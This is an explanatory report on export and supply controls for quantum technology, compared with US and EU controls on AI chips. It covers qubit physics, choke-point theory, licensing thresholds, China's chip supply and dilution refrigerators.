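# Export and supply controls on quantum technology, compared with those on AI chips and biotechnology

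## Quantum technology, choke points and export licences

Quantum technology consists of devices that compute, measure or communicate by controlling single atoms, electrons, particles of light or very small circuits. An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the 2020s, the United States and its allies restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), which only a few firms can make. Quantum devices also depend on a few suppliers of refrigerators, lasers, isotopes and special materials, and governments now require export licences for many of these goods.

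### Qubits

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. A qubit's state can be a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, and is described by two numbers, one for each value. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the two numbers, and destroys the superposition. Qubits can also become entangled, which means that their joint state can't be described by listing the state of each qubit separately. Describing n qubits therefore takes 2ⁿ numbers. According to *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the description of 30 qubits fits in about 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Fifty qubits need more than 16 petabytes, a million times as much.

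A quantum computer returns a single result when it is read, so trying every answer at once would not help on its own. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do that for only a few kinds of problem.

Qubits are also fragile. Engineers therefore spread one unit of information, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits, so that a few failures do not destroy it. But the extra qubits can fail too, so the method helps only if the physical qubits' error rate, p, is below a threshold, p_th. Below the threshold, the logical error rate falls roughly as (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where d, the "code distance", measures how much redundancy the code has.

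Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, using Helios, a machine their employer, Quantinuum, builds. With 13 physical qubits per logical qubit, the error rate was about 5.5 in 10,000 per correction cycle. It fell to about 4 in 100,000 with 37 physical qubits and about 5 in a million with 73. The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It also comes from a memory test, in which the machine only had to keep the information intact.

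### Computing, sensing and communication

Quantum computing attracts the largest promises but has the least practical use so far. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the largest calculation that each of four leading machines could finish successfully, counted roughly in elementary operations. Google's Willow managed 216, an IBM machine 204, and two Quantinuum machines 1,320 and 1,504. Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take about 250 million. Some of the paper's authors work at Quantinuum, so the ranking deserves a little caution, but the differences between the makers are far smaller than the gap between any of these machines and useful work.

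At the pace of recent years, machines without error correction would not close that gap until between 2050 and 2070. This is the reason for the bet on logical qubits, although their overhead currently outweighs their benefit. When Proctor and colleagues ran their test on logical qubits in Helios, using a code chosen for its simplicity, the score dropped from 1,504 to 40.

Quantum computers are improving, though. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that 70 logical qubits had taken about 15 minutes to complete a sampling task that leading classical methods could not complete in any practical time. Researchers choose such tasks because they are hard for ordinary computers; the answers have no practical use. According to a November release from IBM (2026), the experiment ran 438 "hard" operations, the kind that error correction makes resource-intensive (the July announcement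 had given 468). The US government's target is 100,000 of them on 100 logical qubits by late 2028, about 230 times as many. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the competition to reach this target, describes the goal as machines with logical qubits in the low hundreds. Controls on quantum computers in 2026 therefore restrict machines that cannot yet do what governments fear.

Quantum sensing is much closer to use. An atom that a weak magnetic field can disturb is a poor memory, but the same sensitivity makes it a good detector. Quantum sensors measure time, gravity, acceleration and magnetic fields, and one of their nearest-term applications is navigation where jamming has made satellite signals useless. American sensors had reached field trials and early military deployment by March 2026, according to *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American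 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The remaining obstacles are mostly engineering problems. Many sensors still need a vacuum chamber, extreme cold or isolation from vibration, and the whole system has to fit in an aircraft or a submarine.

Quantum communication sends quantum states, usually single particles of light, through fibre or between a satellite and the ground. Its main application is quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a shared secret key and can detect an eavesdropper because intercepting a quantum state changes it. Such networks already operate. China's covered about 12,000 kilometres in early 2025, Krelina reports, and the European Union is building one to connect all its members. Because fibre absorbs light, long routes need relay stations that decrypt the key and encrypt it again, and whoever controls a station can read the key. Networks that carry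 entanglement from end to end would remove this weakness, but they need components that are still in development.

*Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (Ferrazzini, 2025), a consultant's analysis, also distinguishes sensing and communication, which offer partial benefits now, from computing, which remains mainly research. National strengths also differ by branch. CNAS ranks China first in communication and nearly level with the United States in computing and sensing. A country that leads in a branch loses little if others refuse to sell it finished systems, although it may still need their components.

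All three branches are dual-use, with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. According to Krelina, the Chinese armed forces are among the main users of China's quantum network. In computing, the two kinds of use overlap almost completely. Proctor and colleagues compared the requirements of two well-studied problems, breaking RSA-2048 and calculating an energy level of FeMoco, a cluster of atoms at the core of the enzyme bacteria use to fix nitrogen. Breaking RSA-2048 takes 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 million operations of a standard type, while the FeMoco calculation takes 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion operations. Any machine that can do the chemistry is therefore able, or nearly able, to do the codebreaking, so no limit on performance can allow the first and block the second.

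### Five ways to build a qubit

Nobody yet knows which physical system makes the best quantum computer. The field calls each option a modality, and five have serious backing.

- Superconducting circuits are small loops of metal on a chip that carry current without resistance when very cold. They sit in a dilution refrigerator, which cools to thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Google and IBM use them.
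- Trapped ions are charged atoms that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers operate on them. They make few errors but are slow. At their best scores in the benchmark above, Willow ran about 20 million operations a second and Helios about 300.
- Neutral atoms have no charge, so focused laser beams hold them in place. They keep their quantum state for a long time, and the arrays are comparatively easy to enlarge.
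- Photonic machines use particles of light. Their qubits can exist at room temperature, though large machines still need a good deal of cooling equipment.
- Silicon spin qubits store information in the magnetic orientation of single electrons in silicon. Existing chip factories could in principle make them, but in 2025 such systems had only around ten qubits, against hundreds for superconducting ones.

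These differences matter for export control because, as CNAS points out, an input that is central to one modality may be largely unnecessary for another. A ban on dilution refrigerators would hurt a superconducting or silicon spin programme but barely affect one that uses trapped ions.

### What makes a choke point

A choke point is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. A low supplier count is easy to establish but is weak evidence of a choke point, although people often use the term once they have found only two or three suppliers. If a competent buyer could copy the component within a year, or redesign the machine to work without it, the few sellers can charge a good price but have little other leverage.

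A choke point is useful for about as long as the buyer needs to develop a substitute. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a political science article that gave the subject much of its vocabulary, notes that Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of world trade before the First World War. Germany responded to Britain's hold on submarine cables by trying to develop wireless, the kind of substitute that takes years.

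The suppliers' location determines which government can use the choke point. Thin-film lithium niobate, an optical material for quantum devices, comes largely from China, according to CNAS. Any power this supply confers belongs to the Chinese government. If the only suppliers are in three friendly countries, any one of the three can undo the policy by selling what the other two withhold, so all three have to act together.

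Farrell and Newman describe two powers that control of such a position gives. The "chokepoint effect" is the power to cut others off. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can watch everyone, is the power to observe what passes through. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could use it to monitor payments and to exclude a country. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another state's exclusion from the internet. A government therefore needs the legal means as well as the position. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition that yields a bargaining advantage.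 A state may thus withhold a good to trade it for something later.

The theory needs some care when applied to quantum supplies. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. SWIFT became hard to leave because each new bank made it more useful to the rest, so growth strengthened its position. Makers of quantum components have few competitors for a different reason. CNAS finds that demand is too small and scattered to justify private investment in specialised production. This concentration may well weaken as the market grows, because a larger market can support more suppliers, and a government that cares enough can fund a new supplier sooner.

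### How an export licence works

Governments use choke points day to day through licensing. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles this licensing. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items.

Suppose a firm in Colorado wants to sell a laser to a physics institute in China. It first checks the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes controlled goods by their technical properties. Many entries contain a control threshold, the measured performance above which an item may need a licence. The US quantum rule of 2024, for example, sorts quantum computers by their number of qubits and their error rate. A laser below the threshold can usually ship freely, while one above it may need a licence for China but not for Britain, because the rules vary by destination. BIS also keeps a list of organisations to which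 even ordinary goods need a licence. And a seller must apply for a licence, whatever the product's performance, if it knows the product will serve certain military purposes.

The application lists the goods, the quantity, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy can all review it, under a policy set out in the rule. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant the licence. This policy matters at least as much as the threshold, because a rule covering a thousand products is close to a registration system if officials approve nearly every sale, but close to a ban if they presume denial.

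An approved licence may carry conditions, such as a promise not to resell. Exporters must keep records, customs officers can stop a shipment, and BIS can send someone to check that the laser is at the location given in the application. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of their right to export. But a check abroad needs the host government's cooperation, and a dealer in a third country can pass the laser on before anyone checks.

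US law also applies to foreign sellers through a foreign direct product rule, which extends licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. If a foreign supplier uses neither, the US government has to persuade that supplier's government to write its own rule.

A licence system gives a government both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe, monitoring trade and blocking it. The government learns who is buying what from the applications it receives, including those it approves. But buyers who expect a refusal stop applying and look elsewhere, so a strict denial policy deprives the government of much of this information.

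### Denying a rival and securing one's own supply

"Choke point" causes a good deal of confusion because it has two uses. In debates about export controls it means a place where one's own side can cut off a rival, while in debates about industrial policy it means a place where one's own side could run short. The CNAS report is about the risk of running short. CNAS is concerned that American quantum firms buy critical inputs abroad, some of them from China and Russia, and that less than 12 percent of federal quantum funding has gone to component technologies and manufacturing infrastructure. It recommends domestic production, recycling, reserves and agreements with allies.

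The choke points that make the United States vulnerable only partly overlap with those that could be used against China. Lithium niobate, for example, is an American weakness but would be useless as leverage against China. Even when a product is both a weakness and a lever, export controls can conflict with security of supply, because denying sales to China takes customers away from a small supplier that needs enough of them to survive and expand. The market has so few buyers that a few lost sales might decide whether a product line continues.

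Governments have gone furthest in denying access to AI chips. Few companies make them, nothing can quickly replace them, and rule-writers could express their performance as a number. Which of their features made them controllable, and does quantum technology share them?

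## How controls on AI chips work and what they have achieved

AI chips are easier to control than most dual-use goods, mostly because of their physical properties and the way they are manufactured. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make computing power governable. Governments can detect it, exclude people from it and measure it, and only a few companies supply it. The paper covers AI policy in general, including rules for a government's own companies, so these properties need some adjusting before they explain export controls.

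### Why computing power is controllable

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most AI developers wanted in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The building can cover several football fields and needs permits. Its power use is hard to hide, even if the data centre is underground, but satellite photographs don't show what the computers inside are doing.

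Detectability, though, is the weakest of the four properties for export control. Data centres are conspicuous, but customs officers have to find crates of chips, which look much like other crates of electronics.

It is easier to exclude people from using chips than from using data or algorithms. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. But anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper describing an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

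Chips are also easy to measure. Officials can count them, and each has a known speed, memory capacity and rate of exchanging data with other chips. Talent, another input to AI, is harder to measure, and the available measures are things like citation counts.

Governments can apply these controls at points in the supply chain that a few companies dominate. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips and had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which run most AI. It owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and in 2020 it held about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market at 10 nanometres and below, with Samsung holding the rest. (Smaller nanometre figures denote more advanced generations of manufacturing technology.) The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside them and feed them data quickly.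 SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

These market shares are several years old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated. EUV is probably its clearest choke point.

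Sastry and colleagues rated computing power high on all four properties and none of the other inputs (data, algorithms and talent) high on any. A finished AI model scores low on detectability because it is a file that someone can copy. This is the main argument for controlling the hardware, before the model exists.

### The chip thresholds

Until 2022, American chip controls on China mostly targeted named companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 BIS added a rule that covered every buyer in China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded a limit on computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

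The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by missing one. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The processors were as fast at arithmetic as before. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed condition and set two tests, either of which was enough to bring a chip under control, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023).

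Both tests use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula contains a 2 because the industry counts this step as two operations, a convention the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also uses and explains elsewhere in the rule. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two comparable. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest result.

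The second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area in square millimetres of the silicon that does the computing:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. Without a density test, a company could split a large chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and leave the customer to connect them. Each small chip would have a lower TPP than the large one but the same density.

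The controls divide chips into several performance bands. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes an exemption for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, provided their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800.

| Rule | Chips covered |
| --- | --- |
| US, October 2022 | Speed × bit length of at least 4,800, and links of at least 600 GB/s |
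| US, October 2023, upper band | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 |
| US, October 2023, lower band | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| EU, November 2026 | TPP of at least 6,000; or, for data-centre chips, TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000 with density of at least 5.92 |

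Take Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 disputes.

1. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, and it leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the rule ignores.
2. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.
3. The processor's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.
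4. The TPP is more than three times the upper limit of 4,800. The H200 therefore needs a licence for China, and the density makes no difference.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on silicon of the same size, so its TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9. It therefore falls below the lower band, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2.

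The H20 was still useful because Nvidia had cut its arithmetic speed but kept its fast memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, David Feith described the H20 as useful for deploying AI on a large scale. TPP counts only arithmetic, so officials were measuring the wrong thing for that use. BIS eventually required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and when it wrote new rules for the H200, it added a limit on memory speed.

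### Equipment, memory and foreign factories

The October 2022 package also covered chipmaking equipment, because denying China finished chips achieves little if Chinese factories can make equivalent ones. The research firm Rhodium Group (2022) described the purpose of these measures as freezing China's chip industry at its current level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised them a year later.

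The United States could not control the supply of chipmaking tools alone. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers on a chip, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The Dutch government was already refusing to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In principle, this should prevent China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). After negotiations with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules in 2023.

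It was harder to decide what to do about older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. A factory can expose the same layer several times to print finer patterns than the machines' designers intended. This takes longer and ruins more chips, but Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can make seven-nanometre chips this way. BIS has therefore extended its controls to some of these machines and to tools that serve both old and new production lines.

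In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard access to HBM as the main obstacle to Chinese production of advanced AI chips. Memory speed matters because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

Many of these goods never enter the United States, which controls them mainly through the foreign direct product rule. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip and order it from TSMC, which would make it in Taiwan and ship it to China. Because TSMC's factory uses American equipment, TSMC would need a licence from BIS if the chip's performance exceeded the US threshold. A company that ships without a licence risks American penalties, and it also needs American suppliers to keep its factory running.

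BIS first used this approach against chips for Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it wrote one version for advanced computing chips and another for supercomputers, and expanded a third, for listed organisations, to cover 28 involved in supercomputing. For each version, the foreign company checks which American technology went into the product, what the product can do, where it is going and, in some versions, who will use it. The version applies only if all the required conditions are met.

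When BIS invited comments, businesses objected that a rule that applies wherever American technology is used gives foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using it. BIS replied that it would monitor the trend. The risk is limited while nobody else makes comparable tools, but each time the rule extends to less specialised goods, the American part becomes easier to replace.

### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing worldwide, with exemptions for 18 close partners. Most other countries would have received a limited allowance of computing power, with easier terms for approved data centres, while China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump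 administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and approved it in August, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit,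 at about 36,000.

Under the conditions, a company may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to American customers, and the shipments may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported to China, so chips from Taiwan must pass through the United States first.

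That detour also lets the government charge a 25 percent import tariff when the chips arrive for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legal basis as debatable, because the export control statute forbids fees connected with licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Chinese restrictions hindered H200 sales even after the US government became willing to license the chip. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs officers were told to block H200 imports in the same month that BIS relaxed its policy.

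The November 2026 rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule tightened other controls. It restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres and requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also addresses a weakness in the controls on factories, which is that a chipmaker may not know whom a customer represents. In 2024, analysts had found TSMC-made silicon in Huawei's AI processors, four years after BIS cut Huawei off. Factories and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has approved or authorised status. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel, among other places, cannot obtain authorised status.

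The European Union uses the same measures with different thresholds. Its list already covered chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. Since 20 November 2026 it has also covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their density is at least 5.92, according to the National Law Review (2026). A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,500 and a density of 5 would therefore need a licence under American rules but not under European ones. The member states adopted these entries outside the consensus bodies that normally agree on such lists.

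Europe designs few chips of this class, so the equipment added to the list on the same day probably matters more. It includes machines that coat and develop the light-sensitive layer for EUV printing, inspect the masks that carry the pattern, or correct patterns after printing. It also includes tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium in layers one atom thick, if they meet certain conditions.

### How many chips China has

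The controls can be judged by whether they deny China chips, slow its development of AI models or prevent some harm. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

The evidence is best for chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. xAI's data centre in Memphis alone held about as many. Huawei's chips were also slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best at the time, performed roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 12,800. That is around four-fifths of the TPP of Nvidia's H200 and a third of that of its B200, and Huawei had to join two pieces of silicon to reach it.

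China's share of the world's AI computing power was correspondingly small. In a 2025 dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the United States accounted for about 75 percent of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers and China for about 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their machines, so the true ratio of US to Chinese computing power could be quite different.

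Smuggling fills some of the gap. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, smugglers brought in 70 percent as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were probably better than Huawei's.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls on AI chips assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a dealer in another country diverts it, and stop a buyer from combining weaker chips. Officials mostly can't do these things. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that their chips remain in authorised locations. This would give individual chips some of the detectability that data centres already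 have.

Chinese firms have also continued to get chipmaking equipment despite the controls, mostly through legal trade. The US House select committee on China found that they bought $38 billion of it from the five leading toolmakers in one year. GuruFocus reported that this was 66 percent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 percent of the toolmakers' revenue. The committee blamed differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules, which let foreign firms sell tools that their American competitors could not.

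Some of this buying may be a result of the controls. BIS takes a long time to write a rule, so Chinese firms can see it coming and stockpile. They can also buy through companies that are not on any list. In September 2025 BIS listed several Chinese firms that had allegedly supplied controlled equipment to SMIC.

Even so, I see no good reason to doubt that the controls cut China's supply of advanced AI chips. Chinese developers would hardly have paid smugglers, or accepted a chip with a seventh of the H200's computing speed, if they could have ordered H200s freely. I am less sure whether the controls created the Chinese industry that now competes with Nvidia. China announced its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first threshold, but the controls gave Chinese AI companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

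### What the shortage did to Chinese models

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and promised not to let China catch up (CSIS, 2025). The policy has failed by that standard. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best Chinese models were still only months behind late that year.

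An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and suggests that the attempt to preserve a lead may have sped up its loss. It cites the rise of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, from under 2 percent of traffic on the platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. This is good evidence that developers like cheap, capable models, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because people who choose models through a routing service are often looking for a low price.

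Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the fullest case that a focus on hardware is outdated. It argues that smuggling undermines enforcement, that better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, and that countries increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, which often requires only smaller models. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models matched much more expensive American ones through better memory management and synthetic training data.

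DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that the controls failed than it appears, because the company used H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to stay under the 2022 threshold and could sell legally in China until BIS revised the rule. It shows what a very good team could do with chips that the first rule allowed. A team without such chips might have done much worse.

The point about algorithms is stronger. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer has one-fifth of its rival's computing power, about the ratio in Epoch's data. If its supply of chips stays constant, it can match the rival's current model once algorithms are five times as efficient, which takes about 18 months at the slow rate and about five at the fast rate. The actual lag of seven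 months falls within that range, although national totals are a poor guide to how much computing power one company can use for one model.

A chip shortage can delay the targeted country, but only by months at the faster rates of progress. To keep the same lead, the controlling country has to maintain its advantage in computing power indefinitely.

Supporters of the controls can reply that nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese companies had strong engineers, plenty of money and access to published research, and they might have caught up by 2025 if they could also have bought all the chips they wanted. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing resources. The argument is plausible, but it can't be tested directly because it depends on what would have happened without the controls. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank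 Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress in April 2026 to keep the controls and close the loopholes, Bloomberg Law reported in *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

The best model's test score may also be a poor measure of the controls' effect. Developers use more computing power to run models than to train them, so a company that is short of chips may produce an excellent model and then struggle to serve its customers. This complicates Chatham House's third reason, because small models need fewer chips per user, but a country that wants AI throughout its economy will have many users. The alternatives that Chatham House proposes, such as limits on training compute and checks on cloud customers, also depend on knowing who controls the hardware.

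### Preventing harm

The statute behind the controls is about exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. There is much less public evidence on military potential than on chips or models, and a narrower gap between models doesn't show whether the controls have limited that potential.

Barnett explains that chip controls are a poor tool against many particular misuses because a few processors are enough to run a frontier model, even though training one may take 10,000 to 100,000. An army that wants help with planning or hacking can download an open-weight model and run it on a small number of smuggled or domestic chips. The controls have more effect on uses that need a lot of computing power, such as large simulations for weapons design or AI surveillance of a whole population.

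Even that narrower task has proved hard in supercomputing. In 2015, BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology to its public Entity List because of its work on supercomputers linked to nuclear activities. The university had an obvious military role, but Cadence Design Systems, an American company, sold it chip design software until 2021. Cadence pleaded guilty over the sales in July 2025.

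A longer-term argument for controls concerns AI that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Barnett wants governments to remain able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must, which requires knowing where the chips are and who makes them. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chips able to meter their own computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. He warns that time is running out to set up such monitoring while chipmaking is concentrated enough to allow it. Export controls could work against this goal by pushing China to build a complete supply chain of its own. No foreign government could then cut off that supply, and any future limit on AI chips would need China's agreement.

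## Refrigerators and helium-3

The dilution refrigerator is the quantum input that people most often compare with ASML's lithography machines, though the comparison is only partly accurate. Only a handful of companies make dilution refrigerators, and superconducting and silicon-spin computers normally need them. They run on helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from nuclear weapons programmes.

### How a dilution refrigerator cools

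A superconducting qubit has two energy levels that lie very close together. Heat can push it from the lower level to the upper one, which corrupts the information. The chance of finding it in the upper level by accident is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(hf/kT))

where T is the temperature, f is the frequency of the microwaves that switch the qubit, and h and k are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. At a typical frequency of 5 gigahertz, hf/k is 0.24 kelvin. At 4 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid helium, p is nearly one half and the qubit is useless. At 100 millikelvin it is about 8 percent, and at 20 millikelvin about six in a million. Real qubits do worse, because stray heat reaches them through the wiring.

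Aluminium, a common material for these circuits, loses its electrical resistance at 1.2 kelvin, and further cooling is meant to prevent errors. Silicon-spin qubits also have closely spaced energy levels, and CSIS's *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure* gives 10 to 20 millikelvin as the working temperature for both types. The other three modalities generally don't need a dilution refrigerator.

The refrigerator reaches these temperatures in steps.

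1. A device called a pulse tube does the first part. A compressor at room temperature sends pressure waves through ordinary helium gas, helium-4, and the waves carry heat away from the cold end. One stage reaches about 50 kelvin and the next about 4 kelvin.
2. A separate circuit carries helium-3. The pulse tube chills this gas, which then passes through a narrow restriction and turns to liquid.
3. The liquid flows down to the mixing chamber, which holds both isotopes. Below about 0.9 kelvin they separate into two layers, with almost pure helium-3 floating on helium-4 that has a little helium-3 dissolved in it.
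4. Helium-3 atoms cross from the upper layer into the lower one. This takes energy, much as evaporation does, and the atoms draw it from their surroundings. The crossing is the "dilution", and it cools the quantum chip mounted beneath the chamber.
5. A pipe leads from the lower layer up to the still, a warmer chamber at around 1 kelvin. Helium-3 evaporates there far more readily than helium-4. A pump draws it off, more atoms cross the boundary to replace it, and the gas goes back to the start of its circuit.

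Evaporation slows as a liquid gets colder because fewer atoms have the energy to escape. Dilution keeps working because helium-4 can dissolve about 6.6 percent helium-3 even close to absolute zero. No other pair of liquids does this, so the helium-3 in a dilution refrigerator has no substitute.

The amount of heat the mixing chamber can remove is at most about

Cooling power = 84 × n × T²

in watts, where n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second. With a flow of a thousandth of a mole per second, this comes to about 34 millionths of a watt at 20 millikelvin. Commercial machines do about that well. Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing*, give approximate figures for a large refrigerator with two pulse tubes. (Their co-authors include staff of IBM and Bluefors, the largest refrigerator maker.)

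| Stage | Temperature | Heat it can remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulse tubes, first stage | up to 50 K | 25 W |
| Pulse tubes, second stage | 3.6–4.5 K | 2–3 W |
| Still | up to 1.2 K | 4–5 mW |
| Cold plate | up to 0.2 K | 0.1–0.2 mW |
| Mixing chamber | up to 0.02 K | 0.02–0.03 mW |

The coldest stage removes about a hundred-thousandth as much heat as the second pulse-tube stage. Cooling power at a given temperature is therefore the natural measure of a refrigerator's performance, and the licensing rules also use it.

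### The makers

Bluefors, of Finland, dominates the market. CNAS put its share at more than 65 percent of world sales in March 2026. Its smaller competitors included Oxford Instruments in Britain (which has since sold its cryogenics business), Leiden Cryogenics in the Netherlands and ZeroPoint in Canada. The American makers are Maybell Quantum and FormFactor, both in Colorado. Zachary Yerushalmi, a co-host of ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *The Quantum Industrial Base*, counted only three credible Western suppliers (Bluefors, the former Oxford business and Maybell) and thought only two were credible at scale.

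Two low-temperature physicists, Rob Blaauwgeers and Pieter Vorselman, founded Bluefors in 2008, according to Physics World. They built the business on "dry" refrigerators, which use pulse tubes instead of the liquid helium supply that older designs needed. Bluefors reports more than 700 employees, more than 1,700 low-temperature measurement systems delivered, and 2025 revenue of €217 million, which is roughly the price of a single EUV lithography machine.

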